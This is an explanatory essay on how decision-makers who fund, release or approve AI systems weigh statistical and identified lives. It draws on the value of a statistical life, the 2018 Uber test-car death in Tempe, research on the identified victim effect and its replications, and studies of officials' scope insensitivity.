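# How Executives, Program Managers and Regulators Weigh Lives and Risk When Deploying AI

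## What is a statistical life, and who decides about such lives when AI is deployed?

Executives, investors, public program managers and regulators decide which artificial intelligence (AI) systems to fund, release or approve. Some of these decisions cause deaths and others prevent them, but the people who make them rarely meet anyone affected. At best, they have an estimate of how many people will die or survive. Economists use the term "statistical life" for an expected or prevented death in a population when nobody can say whose it is. An identified victim is a particular person whom others know to be harmed or in danger, even if they don't know the person's name.

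Road traffic supplies an example of each. On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car driven by software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Beene and Levin (2019) reported in *The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian in 2018* that federal investigators had released more than 400 pages of documents on her death. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, estimated that 36,640 people died in traffic nationwide in 2025, 2,614 fewer than the 39,254 in 2024 (*Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*). Presumably some people are alive who would have died if 2025 had been like 2024, but no one, including them, can tell who they are.

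### Schelling's distinction

The economist Thomas Schelling distinguished between identified and statistical lives in his 1968 essay "The Life You Save May Be Your Own". *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"* (Jenni and Loewenstein, 1997) quotes its best-known passage. If a six-year-old girl with brown hair needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will prolong her life until Christmas, strangers will swamp the post office with coins for her. But if it is reported that without a sales tax the hospitals of Massachusetts will deteriorate and cause "a barely perceptible increase in preventable deaths", few people will give money. Schelling offered this as an observation, and psychologists only later began testing it in experiments.

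The line between statistical and identified lives is not sharp. Hammitt and Treich (2007), in *Statistical vs. identified lives in benefit-cost analysis*, treat the distinction as a matter of information, so the lives at stake come closer to being identified as more is known about how a risk differs from person to person. Jenni and Loewenstein describe a continuum, from a small risk spread over a whole population to certain death for every member of a group. For example, a forecast that air accidents will kill 120 passengers over the next twelve months describes a risk spread over the millions who fly, but once a plane has gone down and killed everyone aboard, the group at risk consists only of those who died.

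Herzberg also went from being a statistical life to an identified one. When Uber chose how to test its cars in Tempe, she was one of many people with a tiny chance of encountering one in the dark. We can judge that choice ex ante, by each person's chances before the outcome, or ex post, by who was in fact harmed.

### Expected deaths and the value of a statistical life

Expected deaths are the number of people exposed to a risk multiplied by the probability that each dies from it. Suppose a city region adopts AI software to sort emergency calls, and its errors add a 1-in-100,000 risk of death for each of a million residents. The expected number of additional deaths is then 1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10.

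The ten expected deaths are an average. If the errors occur independently, the actual number will usually be between four and sixteen. But a 1-in-100,000 chance of a single failure that killed all million residents would also give each resident a 1-in-100,000 risk, and the expected deaths would again be ten. Multiplying risk by population can therefore give the same result for a steady series of small accidents and an unlikely catastrophe, which matters for anyone who applies this method to advanced AI.

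The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the total that many people would pay for small risk reductions that together prevent one expected death. If each of the million residents would pay $130 to remove the added risk, they would together pay $130 million to prevent ten expected deaths, or $13 million per death. Dividing one resident's payment by the risk gives the same answer, since the size of the population cancels out:

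VSL = $130 ÷ (1/100,000) = $13 million

Alan Krupnick, an economist at the research institute Resources for the Future, describes the value of a statistical life (VSL) as the value of "reducing your risk of death by a little bit". Nobody in the example has $13 million or has offered to pay that much for anything.

US agencies set their own figures. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now puts the VSL at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. The department has raised the figure from $9.1 million in 2012 to account for changes in prices and real incomes. At $14.2 million per life, preventing the ten deaths is worth $142 million. A safeguard that removed the whole risk would therefore pass a benefit-cost test if it cost $100 million, but would fail at $200 million unless it brought other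 benefits.

Such figures come mainly from wages. Sunstein (2013) explains in *The value of a statistical life* that if workers on average require $900 to take on a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, the VSL is $9 million. Agencies also use surveys of what people would pay to avoid a small risk, though the questions are hypothetical and unfamiliar. The early wage studies that Sunstein lists produced values from $0.7 million to $16.3 million, so a single official number rests on estimates that once varied more than twentyfold.

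One reason the VSL is awkward to apply to AI is that it rises with income, because richer people can spend more on safety. Broughel's *Rethinking the Value of Life* cites estimates of around $100,000 for Ethiopia and more than $16 million for Norway. US agencies generally apply one average to everyone in the country, but a company that released a product worldwide and used local values would give one death in Norway the same weight as about 160 deaths in Ethiopia.

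The VSL may also depend on whether people are asked to pay to remove a risk or to accept money for taking one on. Sunstein imagines people who would pay $25 to eliminate an existing risk of 1 in 100,000 but demand $100 to accept a new risk of the same size. These amounts imply VSLs of $2.5 million and $10 million. A new AI system often imposes a new risk, which seems to favor the higher figure, although Sunstein notes that the gap appears to vanish in wage studies. Sunstein also thinks the case for using willingness to pay is strongest when the people protected bear the full cost of their protection and know what they are buying. The case is weaker for a pedestrian who shares a road with a test car, because the pedestrian is not a customer and may not know the car is there.

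Officials restrict the VSL to statistical lives. The White House budget office's 2003 instructions to agencies, which are in force again after a short-lived revision, state that the term has "no application to an identifiable individual". Broughel calls the distinction between valuing risks and valuing lives semantic, because an agency that expects a rule to save two people multiplies the VSL by two. That seems right as arithmetic, but it leaves open whether the dollar value should change once somebody learns whose lives they are.

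Officials can also decline to use a VSL. ABC News (2026) reported that in January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of its rules for fine particles and ozone, citing uncertainty in the estimates. Its administrator said the agency would still consider lives saved.

### Whose valuation counts

*The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)* (Banzhaf, 2013) traces the VSL to a dispute over how to value aircrews' lives between the US Air Force and the RAND Corporation, a think tank that advised it. Around 1950, RAND's analysts compared more than 400,000 combinations of bombs and bombers for a strike on the Soviet Union. They gave the aircrews' lives zero weight because they saw no way to quantify them, and recommended sending large numbers of cheap, vulnerable propeller planes. The Air Force's leaders, many of them former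 pilots, were furious.

Jack Carlson, a former fighter pilot and a student of Schelling's, approached the problem in 1963 by examining Air Force spending. The Air Force had estimated that an ejection capsule for the B-58 bomber would cost $80 million to design. Carlson allowed for overruns and upkeep, assumed that the capsule would save between one and three lives a year, and concluded that the minimum value the Air Force had placed on a pilot's life was between $1.17 million and $9 million. This is a revealed preference, a valuation inferred from what someone decided rather than what they said.

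Carlson's number reflected how the commanders valued lives. Five years later, Schelling asked "Worth to whom?" and answered that it was to the people who may die. The modern value of a statistical life follows Schelling, so an official who uses it is supposed to apply the preferences of the people at risk, regardless of how the official feels about their deaths. Where nobody requires such a calculation, the decision-maker's own way of weighing lives can influence the decision much more.

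### Acceptable risk, aggregate benefit and utilitarian judgment

Acceptable risk is the level of risk at which a decision-maker is willing to proceed. The decision-maker may state it as a number or a rule, or only imply it. Officials who know about the ten expected deaths from the emergency-call software and adopt it anyway have accepted an added risk of 1 in 100,000 per resident, whether or not they wrote that down.

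They might well have a good reason. Suppose the software also sends ambulances faster and so prevents thirty deaths a year, while its errors cause ten deaths in the same year. The aggregate benefit is the total gains minus the total harms for everyone affected. Counting only deaths, that is twenty fewer a year. If all million residents share the risk and the protection equally, each one's chance of dying falls by 2 in 100,000, so everyone gains ex ante, even though ex post about ten people have died who would otherwise have lived.

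Now suppose that the errors fall entirely on 100,000 rural residents, who get none of the faster ambulances. The total is unchanged, but each of them faces an added risk of 1 in 10,000 for the sake of people in town. Psychologists would call approving the software on those terms a utilitarian judgment, because it accepts harm to a few to prevent greater harm to others. A person can make such a judgment without accepting utilitarianism as a moral theory. Hammitt and Treich quote Schelling's view that many people could not even say "whether one should die that two may live" once the individuals were identified.

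### The decision-makers and what they control

Decision-makers here are the executives, investors, program managers and regulators who fund, release or approve AI systems. Each group controls something different.

Investors can withhold money or attach conditions to it, but they do not usually run the tests. Beene and Levin noted that by 2019, companies such as General Motors and Alphabet had put billions of dollars into self-driving vehicles.

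Executives decide whether a system leaves the laboratory, when, and with what safeguards. At Uber, these decisions included ordinary choices about braking and staffing. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, the situation exceeded the limits Uber had specified for the system's braking response. Uber's design also ruled out emergency braking just to lessen the force of an impact. It relied on the human operator to step in, but the operator was looking at a phone. Uber had cut back to one operator per car less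 than five months before the crash, according to Beene and Levin.

Program managers use public money to buy or fund systems for an army, a hospital service or a benefits office, so they choose what the people who depend on those services will get. No one in the Tempe case had this role, but the officers who paid for the B-58's ejection capsule are an older example of it.

Regulators decide whether companies may test or deploy AI, and when they require nothing of companies, they give permission by default. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of Herzberg's death. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators, the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of testing, and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired. It recommended that Arizona require developers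 to apply for permission to test, with a plan for managing crash risk, and have a group of experts evaluate each application before granting a permit.

### Three grades of evidence

Some research on how executives, program managers and regulators think about lives and risk bears more directly on AI than the rest. The best evidence comes from studies of people who make decisions about AI, such as a survey of executives at AI companies or an experiment in which regulators who approve AI systems choose between policies. Even these participants are only answering a questionnaire, and they may choose differently when money and careers are at stake.

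Much more of the research concerns executives and officials outside AI, in car safety, drug approval, aviation and public spending. Findings of this grade are carried over to AI, and Carlson's calculation is one that shows why this must be done with care. Carlson thought the Air Force's figures were high partly because its commanders had often been pilots themselves and identified with the crews, and partly because spending on their safety showed the crews that they mattered. An executive who releases software to millions of strangers may have neither motive.

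The remaining grade is inference from conduct or public statements. When Uber moved to a single operator, its executives may have judged the added risk negligible, or they may have known the risk and accepted it to save money or time. It is also possible that nobody at the company estimated the risk. Beene and Levin reported that the testing unit had no formal safety plan and no manager focused on preventing accidents, which makes this last explanation plausible but doesn't prove it. Statements can reveal even less about how executives weighed risk, as with "do the right thing", one of the values Uber promoted to its employees.

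None of these grades alone can show that a decision-maker reasoned badly. Calling a tendency a bias requires a standard of correct judgment, and scholars dispute the standard. Jenni and Loewenstein found that some scholars deplored the extra effort for identified victims as irrational, while others praised it as humane. A community may spend millions to rescue a trapped miner but refuse $200,000 for a guardrail that would save a life every year. According to the economist Robert Frank's account on Econlib, Schelling held that this was not economically irrational, because abandoning a known person in distress is different from running a small risk on the road.

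## Do people care more about an identified victim?

The trapped miner and the guardrail suggest that people do more for identified victims than for an equal number of statistical ones. Psychologists call this claimed tendency the identified (or identifiable) victim effect. They often cite Jessica McClure, an eighteen-month-old who spent 58 hours trapped in a well in Texas in 1987. Strangers sent her family more than $700,000. But Jessica was also very young, blameless and on live television, and rescuers could reach her, so we can't tell from the donations alone why people gave.

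### Four possible causes

Jenni and Loewenstein tried to separate the possible causes. One is vividness. Reporters describe the victim, interview her tearful parents and broadcast the rescue as it happens, but they can't do this for the unknown people in a forecast of deaths. Another is certainty. The child in the well will die unless someone acts, whereas a statistical death is only likely, and people tend to give extra weight to certain losses. For example, most would rather take a 50:50 chance of losing $100 than lose $50 for sure.

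A third possible cause is the share of the endangered group that a rescue would save. Freeing Jessica saves one person out of one, while a road safety program that prevents 25 deaths may be preventing 25 out of 50,000. Finally, timing may matter, because people usually decide about an identified victim after the event that endangers them, when they can ask who is to blame, and about statistical victims before it.

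These causes tend to occur together. A victim who is certain to die, for example, makes up 100% of her own group. Jenni and Loewenstein therefore wrote pairs of scenarios that differed in one respect and kept the others as constant as possible. They recruited 127 students and visitors to a shopping mall and two student centers. Of these, 86 rated the importance of each scenario on a five-point scale, with other questions between paired scenarios. The other 41 saw each pair side by side and said which scenario was more important, if either. An effect should appear in both the ratings and the side-by-side comparisons if it reflects a principle that people endorse, but only in the ratings if it is a gut reaction.

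| Scenarios compared (A v. B) | Ratings: A higher / B higher / same | Side by side: A / B / same |
|---|---|---|
| Described v. anonymous victim of a road accident | 8 / 13 / 64 | 4 / 1 / 35 |
| Ten certain v. ten expected deaths from yogurt | 26 / 6 / 54 | 11 / 8 / 19 |
| Saving 25 of 25 v. 25 of 50,000 road deaths | 44 / 13 / 29 | 21 / 3 / 17 |
| Finding someone after v. before exposure to a pesticide | 12 / 24 / 50 | 7 / 9 / 25 |

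"Same" was the most common answer for every cause except the share saved, which still affected people's preferences when they saw the two programs together. Certainty affected the ratings but made no difference when people compared the programs side by side. Vividness made no significant difference. The result for timing was the opposite of the prediction, with more people favoring action before the exposure.

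A program that saves 25 out of 25 people may sound more effective, so Jenni and Loewenstein ran a stricter test with 121 visitors to Pittsburgh's airport. Everyone who answered this question read about the same barriers and overpass, at an intersection where two pedestrians had died in each of the past three years. Only the comparison figure varied, with the two deaths described as two of four at the intersection, two of 112 in the region or two of 1,700 in the state. Average priority, adjusted for how each person used the scale, fell from 0.66 to 0.19 to −0.25 as the comparison group grew. The result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p < .06). None of the other three causes had a significant effect, and people said they cared least about an earthquake victim when the description included a photograph of the victim.

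Jenni and Loewenstein concluded that the identified victim effect might be due entirely to the share of people at risk who are saved. They did not think this made the share a good guide to policy, because the group at risk from almost any hazard can be defined in more than one way. For example, a disease that kills everyone in the susceptible 10% of a population causes as many deaths as one that kills 10% of a population in which everyone is susceptible.

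One scenario put the airport visitors roughly in the position of a decision-maker by asking them to imagine running a hospital on a tight budget. Some read that they had refused a costly treatment with a 0.1% chance of saving a particular child from lead poisoning. Others read that they had refused to screen all local children, when there was a 0.1% chance that any child would be exposed to a fatal level of lead. In both stories a child died. People felt more responsible for the child refused treatment, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. This difference is the identified victim effect with all four of its causes present, though it measures anticipated guilt rather than what anyone would have spent.

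### A victim whom nobody describes

In *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, Small and Loewenstein (2003) doubted that the share of people saved fully explained why people care more about an identified victim. Any detail about a victim, even a name, might win sympathy for its own sake, so they varied only whether chance or a charity had already determined who the victim was, and told participants nothing more about that person.

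In a laboratory experiment, 76 students each received $10 in tokens, and half then lost theirs by drawing a card. Each student who kept the money could share it with one of the losers, known only by a number. Some drew the loser's number before deciding how much to give, and others drew it just afterwards. Those who drew first gave $3.42 on average, compared with $2.12 for those who drew afterwards (p = .02). About the same proportion gave nothing in both groups, so knowing the number beforehand mainly affected how much people gave.

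The second experiment used a real charity, Habitat for Humanity, which builds houses for poor families. The researchers paid 234 people in public places around Pittsburgh $5 for an unrelated survey, then handed them a letter describing four families on the waiting list. In one version the charity had already chosen which family would get the next house, and in the other it would choose later. Neither version identified the family. Donations averaged $2.93 when the charity had chosen and $2.33 when it had not (p = .05).

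The share saved was the same in both versions, so it can't explain the difference. Small and Loewenstein couldn't show that emotion explained it either. In a follow-up survey, 42 students who read one letter or the other reported similar sympathy for the family. The p-value also overstates the strength of the laboratory result, because the researchers assigned whole sessions of about ten students to a condition. With roughly eight sessions, one unusually generous group could have changed the result substantially.

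### Teaching people about the effect

Telling people that they treat lives inconsistently might make them more consistent. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) tested this in *Sympathy and callousness* with 121 people at a university in Pennsylvania. Each had just earned $5 and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. Some saw a picture of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali, and read about her poverty. Others read statistics, for example that food shortages in Malawi were affecting more than three million children. Half of each group first read a short lesson on how people react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics.

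| Average donation | Without the lesson | With the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Rokia | $2.83 | $1.36 |
| Statistical victims | $1.17 | $1.26 |

The lesson made people more consistent by halving what they gave to Rokia. People told that donors give "more" to identified victims may have taken this to mean "too much", so the researchers ran the lesson again with 99 people and told half of them that donors give less to statistical victims. Donations stayed low under both wordings, with every group averaging between $1.00 and $1.43.

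Two further experiments left out the lesson. In one, with 159 people, those who saw only Rokia gave an average of $2.38, those who saw only statistics gave $1.14, and those who saw both gave $1.43. In the other, 165 people first answered either arithmetic problems or questions about their feelings. The arithmetic group gave less to Rokia than the feelings group did, but the two groups did not differ significantly in what they gave to statistical victims.

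Small and colleagues inferred that deliberate thought can suppress sympathy but does little to create it. If they are right, analysis may do little to make executives care more about statistical lives. They did not claim that people gave Rokia too much, since there is no correct amount to give a stranger. They also allowed that deliberation might increase generosity in other cases, such as toward people of another country or class for whom donors feel little immediate sympathy.

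### The effect shrinks

Later work has cast doubt on the effect. Lee and Feeley pooled 41 results in 2016 and found an average correlation of r = .05 between identification and helping. That corresponds to about a tenth of a standard deviation, or roughly 23 cents if donations vary as much as they did in the Habitat experiment, where Small and Loewenstein found a difference of 60 cents. Lee and Feeley thought the effect was reliable mainly under particular conditions, such as when people saw a photograph of a single poor child who bore little responsibility for being in need.

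Even .05 may be too high, because journals are more likely to publish experiments that find an effect. *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* (Majumder, Tai and colleagues, 2024) describes a reanalysis of the same results by Maier, Wong and Feldman that adjusted for this bias. The adjusted estimate was r = 0.002, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.004, and the data were about fifteen times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one.

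Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* argues that the statistical method can pull a real effect toward zero because it averages over models, including one that assumes no effect. That is a fair reason not to treat 0.002 as a precise measurement, but the three largest experiments in the pool found effects close to zero before any adjustment. One of them had 12,802 participants and found r = 0.004. The usual approximation gives a 95% interval of about −0.013 to 0.021, which excludes even Lee and Feeley's modest average.

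Maier, Wong and Feldman also ran their own version of the experiments by Small and colleagues. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, reports that identification accounted for none of the variation in donations (partial eta squared = .000, 95% interval .000 to .003). In the original experiment with the lesson, partial eta squared was .06.

Majumder and colleagues also tested the influential finding in *The identified victim effect* (Kogut and Ritov, 2005) that identification increased giving only when there was a single victim. In the original study, 112 students in Jerusalem read about either one sick child or eight who needed an expensive drug. Some students were given names, ages and pictures, and others were not. For a single child, identification raised the amount students said they would give by 0.62 standard deviations, but the sample was small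 and the 95% interval was wide, from 0.07 to 1.16.

Majumder and colleagues recruited 2,003 Americans online and kept 1,835 after exclusions, about half of them in conditions that matched the original ones. People said they would donate $2.75 of an imagined $5 for the identified child and $2.85 for the unidentified one, a difference of −0.05 standard deviations (interval −0.23 to 0.13). Identifying the victims made no difference for the group of eight either.

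### Objections to the replications

The replications differed somewhat from the originals. Majumder and colleagues blurred the children's pictures slightly, gave them American names and replaced an open question about money with a choice of whole dollars from $0 to $5. Many people chose $5, which could have hidden some of the difference between conditions.

I doubt that this accounts for the whole result.

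The same question was sensitive enough to detect another bias, since people offered less for children described as Russian than for children described as American. The choice of participants is also unlikely to explain the result. *Factors impacting effective altruism* (Chan and Feldman, 2025) reproduced several other biases in giving in a similar online sample of 1,403 Americans, including a preference for helping one's own group (0.52 standard deviations).

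A more serious concern is that Majumder and colleagues asked about hypothetical donations. This cannot explain why their result differed from Kogut and Ritov's, because the students in that earlier experiment also answered a hypothetical question. But people may feel more for an identified victim and give more only when the money is real. Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll (2024), in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, found half of this pattern in five studies with 7,996 participants. Identifying a child strengthened people's feelings but did not raise their hypothetical donations. In one study, a personal letter from the parents of a child who had died of cancer produced stronger feelings than an account of a hospital's work, but people who read the letter offered less money.

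Several of the original findings have not been contradicted, mainly because these replications did not test them. Majumder and colleagues repeated only the second of Kogut and Ritov's three experiments, so they did not test the third, which used real money. Neither failed replication tested Small and Loewenstein's claim that merely settling who the victim is makes people care more. The evidence for that claim comes from 310 people, with p-values of .02 and .05, so it would be unwise to rely on it until someone repeats the experiments with a much larger sample.

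Researchers have separately tested Jenni and Loewenstein's preferred explanation, the share of people saved. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues reported in 1997 that people would rather save 4,500 lives out of 11,000 than 4,500 out of 250,000. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021) repeated those experiments with 4,799 participants, and Majumder and colleagues cite the replication as a reason for caution about the original.

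### One appeal at a time, or several side by side

Most of these experiments showed each person a single appeal, which researchers call separate evaluation. The results can change in joint evaluation, where people see the options together. According to Small and colleagues, Kogut and Ritov found in another 2005 paper that people gave more to one identified victim than to an identified group when they saw only one of the two, but gave similar amounts when they saw both.

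Erlandsson (2021), in *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested*, compared separate evaluation, joint evaluation and forced choice across ten studies with 9,187 participants. Participants rated medical projects, allocated resources to them or chose which to carry out. In some versions the two projects were equally efficient, and in others one did more good for the same resources. The unequal versions are the harder test, because favoring the identified victims means saving fewer lives. Participants did not prefer saving fewer identified lives to saving more statistical ones.

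Real donations also provide some evidence. Meier's *Compassion for all* analyzed campaigns on GoFundMe, a crowdfunding site where visitors see many appeals at once, and found that campaigns with more apparent victims raised more money. Vuković (2025) concluded that a charity should show a single beneficiary when donors see one request, and around five or six when they compare several. However, Meier did not assign campaigns at random and could control only for their category and description. The study also compared one visible victim with several, so it provides little evidence about people whom nobody can identify.

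### From donors to executives and regulators

The participants in these experiments were students, travelers, passers-by and online workers, many of whom were dividing $5. None of the experiments studied executives, regulators or people who make decisions about AI. The results may not apply to such a different group, and the effect now looks small at best. Separate evidence would be needed to argue that executives neglect the people their systems might kill because those people are unidentified.

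Erlandsson's participants did not sacrifice a larger number of statistical lives for identified ones when they compared the options side by side. Executives comparing launch dates and regulators comparing two rules also see their options side by side. A meeting about what to do after a test car has killed a named pedestrian is closer to separate evaluation, so identification might have more influence there.

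Donors are also deciding whether to help someone whose trouble they did not cause. A company that releases a dangerous product creates the risk and may profit from it. This could weaken executives' concern for the victims, or guilt could strengthen it. A named victim can also lead to a lawsuit, press coverage and an investigation. If executives respond more strongly to a named death than to a forecast of ten deaths, they may be responding to those consequences, and a donation experiment cannot measure how much of the response they explain.

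The preference for saving a larger share of a group may carry over more easily to decisions about deploying AI, if the finding holds up, because people preferred the higher share even when they could see that the number of lives was the same. Staff who prepare a decision often choose the comparison group. They could describe ten expected deaths from a medical AI system as ten among 200 patients with a rare condition or ten among a million users, and the same executive might give the first description more attention.

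Majumder and colleagues' participants offered about as much for one sick child as for eight, whether or not they knew the children's names. The failed replications therefore do not show that people give enough weight to statistical lives. If decision-makers are also insensitive to the number of people at risk, this could distort decisions about AI far more than a preference for identified victims would, because small and large deployments often differ mainly in how many people they expose.

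## Do officials respond to the number of people affected more than the public does?

Scope insensitivity means that the value people place on a program or harm rises much less than in proportion to the number of people affected. Much of the evidence for it comes from members of the public, such as the donors who offered about as much for one sick child as for eight. Officials might do better, since comparing programs of different sizes is part of their job, so several researchers have put the same questions to ordinary people and to officials or other professionals. None of these professionals were studied as decision-makers on AI, so applying the findings below to AI means extrapolating from other work, mainly public spending and medicine.

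### What 191 officials would pay for a program

*Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact* (Toma and Bell, 2022) reports a survey of 191 mostly senior employees of 22 US federal agencies whose jobs involved evidence about government programs. Each participant read descriptions of six hypothetical programs, such as community care for people with Alzheimer's disease. For about six in ten participants, the programs matched their own agency's work. Participants chose the highest cost at which they would support funding each program, from a list ranging from less than $1,000 to $1 billion.

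Each description stated the program's aim in one sentence and listed three features in bullet points: the number of people the program would reach, what it would change for them and how long the effect would last. Toma and Bell randomly varied all three features. The change could be an outcome that mattered in itself, such as joining a health group, or an intermediate one, such as clicking on an advertisement for the group. If it was intermediate, the description also stated how often it would lead to the outcome that mattered.

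Toma and Bell multiplied the features together to measure impact in person-years. For example, suppose a program reaches a million people, raises the share who click by 10 percentage points, and leads one in 100 of those extra clickers to join the group for a year:

1,000,000 × 0.10 × 0.01 × 1 year = 1,000 person-years

The strongest version of each program had 1,000 times the impact of the weakest. Toma and Bell used an elasticity to measure how the amount officials would pay changed with impact. An elasticity of 1 would mean that the amount rises in proportion to impact, and 0 would mean that impact makes no difference. The officials' elasticity was 0.33 (90% interval 0.21 to 0.45), according to *Understanding and Improving How Policymakers Respond to Program Impact*, a summary by the Office of Evaluation Sciences, the government unit that ran the survey. Toma and Bell's 2024 paper of the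 same title in the *Journal of Public Economics* gives the same main figures.

At an elasticity of 0.33, a program with ten times the impact is worth only about 2.1 times as much (10^0.33), and one with 1,000 times the impact is worth only about ten times as much. Toma and Bell's equation implies that doubling the impact raises the value by about 26%. They report 33%, but multiplying the elasticity by the percentage change in impact is accurate only for small changes.

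They gave a similar survey to a representative sample of 500 Americans. The public's elasticity was 0.21, so a tenfold rise in impact multiplied the value by about 1.6. The officials look more responsive than the public, but a gap of this size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.147).

### The number of people by itself

The overall figures combine three features, and the officials' apparent advantage did not come from the number of people affected. For that feature alone, Toma and Bell found an elasticity of 0.24 for officials and 0.32 for the public. The difference is well within the margin of error, so the experiment provides no evidence that officials respond more than the public to the number of people affected.

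Officials did respond much more than the public to how long a program's effects lasted, with an elasticity of 0.58 compared with 0.26. Toma and Bell suggest that days, months and years are easy to grasp, and that an effect lasting only a few days stands out, but this should help the public just as much. Officials may respond more because they have seen more programs whose benefits faded, though nobody has tested this.

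If regulators weighed risks as these officials weighed benefits, exposing 1,000 times as many people to the same AI risk would trouble them only about five times as much (1,000^0.24 ≈ 5). This is an extrapolation, because Toma and Bell asked about programs that help people, and officials may weigh additional deaths differently from additional beneficiaries.

Officials' real decisions could be more or less responsive to the number of people affected than their survey answers were. Only 13% of those invited completed the survey, and the researchers recruited many of them through agency staff who specialize in evidence, so typical officials may pay less attention to impact. The survey also put the numbers in bullet points, which made them hard to miss. On the other hand, real funding decisions can take months and involve colleagues, while the median participant finished the survey in 23 minutes.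 Markus Goldstein, an economist at the World Bank, noted in *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?* that the answers were closer to first impressions and left out politics.

The list of prices stopped at $1 billion, which may also have lowered the estimate slightly. Anyone who would pay $3 million for the weakest version of a program could not choose 1,000 times as much for the strongest.

### Difficulty or preference?

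An elasticity below 1 is not necessarily a mistake, because an official may value a program partly for its political appeal or the credit for launching it, and neither has to grow with the number of people it helps. But it could be a mistake if the official wants to reward impact and doesn't know how to turn three unfamiliar numbers into a price.

Toma and Bell express the difference in a simple model. Suppose an official starts with a prior guess *p* about a program's impact and reads evidence that the impact is *m*. The official adjusts only part of the way toward the evidence, so that

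perceived impact = λ*m* + (1 − λ)*p*

where λ is between 0 and 1 and falls as the judgment gets harder. If the official gives impact a weight of *w* when valuing programs, an extra unit of *m* adds only *w* × λ to the value. A low *w* reflects a preference and a low λ reflects difficulty, but the two look the same in the officials' answers.

To separate them, Toma and Bell tried two decision aids that should make the judgment easier without changing what officials want. One showed two versions of the same program side by side, the strongest version and a weaker one that differed in a single feature. The other, an impact calculator, showed the annual cost per person helped next to each price on the list. Participants could have worked out this figure from the description, so the calculator added no information.

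The table gives the elasticity under each condition and, in brackets, the resulting change in value when impact rises tenfold.

| | Officials | Public |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 0.33 (×2.1) | 0.21 (×1.6) |
| Impact calculator | 0.53 (×3.4) | 0.38 (×2.4) |
| Side-by-side display | 0.59 (×3.9) | 0.46 (×2.9) |
| Both aids together | not tested | 0.60 (×4.0) |

For officials, the calculator raised the elasticity by 0.20 (p = 0.024) and the side-by-side display raised it by 0.26 (p = 0.001). Both aids worked mainly by lowering the value officials gave to weak programs, while the strongest programs kept about the same value. With the side-by-side display, officials readily saw which of two programs was better, but they distinguished less between a program with a tenth of the impact and one with a thousandth.

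Officials who had used either aid were no more responsive when they later judged a program without it. Toma and Bell therefore recommend building such aids into the documents officials read when making a decision, and having officials consider several programs on the same day.

Other results also point to difficulty as a reason for the low elasticity. Officials who felt more certain of their answers responded more to impact, as did those who assessed programs from their own policy area. Members of the public who did better on a short numeracy test were also more responsive. Toma and Bell asked a separate group of 250 members of the public how much a program's value should change when its impact rises tenfold, and the most common answer was tenfold. Goldstein took this as a sign that preferences did not cause the low elasticity.

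That conclusion is too strong for officials, since the people who gave this answer were members of the public, and the question contained the number ten, which made it an easy answer to give. The calculator is better evidence because it changed officials' own valuations without giving them new information. But showing them the cost per person may have suggested that they should judge programs by it. The side-by-side display didn't suggest a formula and worked at least as well, so difficulty probably accounts for a good part of the insensitivity. Preference may account for some of the rest, because officials' elasticity was still below 0.6 with either aid.

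### Doctors, health planners, firefighters and midwives

Someone who responds weakly to numbers may still be willing to harm one person to save five, so researchers have studied utilitarian judgment separately. Katie Ransohoff and the psychologist Joshua Greene compared the utilitarian judgments of 84 doctors, 69 public health professionals and 110 people in unrelated jobs. Public health professionals work more like regulators than doctors do, because they plan campaigns and allocate resources for whole populations.

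Medical Xpress' *How doctors and public health officials deal with dilemmas* reported results from a 2010 conference talk. In one dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless the participant pushes a man off a bridge into its path. Twelve percent of doctors were willing to push him, compared with 21% of public health professionals. In a more realistic case, fewer than a third of the doctors but almost half of the public health professionals would take a critically ill patient off life support so that several others could use the machine.

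The groups had only 84 and 69 people, although the article calls the differences between them vast. A gap as large as the one between 12% and 21% would arise by chance about one time in seven in groups of that size. The life-support result is somewhat stronger.

Greene thought the results probably reflected doctors' oath to do no harm. Yet the doctors' answers did not differ significantly from those of people in unrelated jobs, who had taken no such oath. The public health professionals' answers are the ones that need explaining, and there are at least three possibilities. Their training may have taught them to think about populations, people who already thought that way may have chosen the profession, or being responsible for a whole population may change how anyone judges.

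Daniel Wikler, a bioethicist who helped design the study, said the next step was to test public health professionals before and after their training. If their answers changed while those of similar people who did not take the course stayed the same, that would suggest the training was responsible. If they were already more utilitarian on the first day, it would suggest that people with those views tend to choose the field.

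A 1990 experiment by Redelmeier and Tversky bears on whether a person's role affects these choices. They reported that doctors often made different choices when they considered one patient than when they considered a group of similar patients. Doctors answered both versions, so neither training nor choice of career could easily explain the difference. Students showed a similar pattern. They were more likely to recommend a risky treatment with a better average outcome for one woman with a blood condition than for many women with it.

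The finding has not held up well. Dekay, Nickerson and colleagues (2000), in *Further Explorations of Medical Decisions for Individuals and for Groups*, noted that more recent studies had not found the discrepancy. They put the blood-condition case to members of the public and could not reproduce the original result, although their sample was large enough to detect it. Hux, Levinton and Naylor (1994) found that doctors' willingness to prescribe a drug to one patient did not differ from their willingness to recommend it in a guideline. However, asking a doctor to imagine a group only weakly imitates a planner's role, because a planner also has to keep to a budget and never meets the patient.

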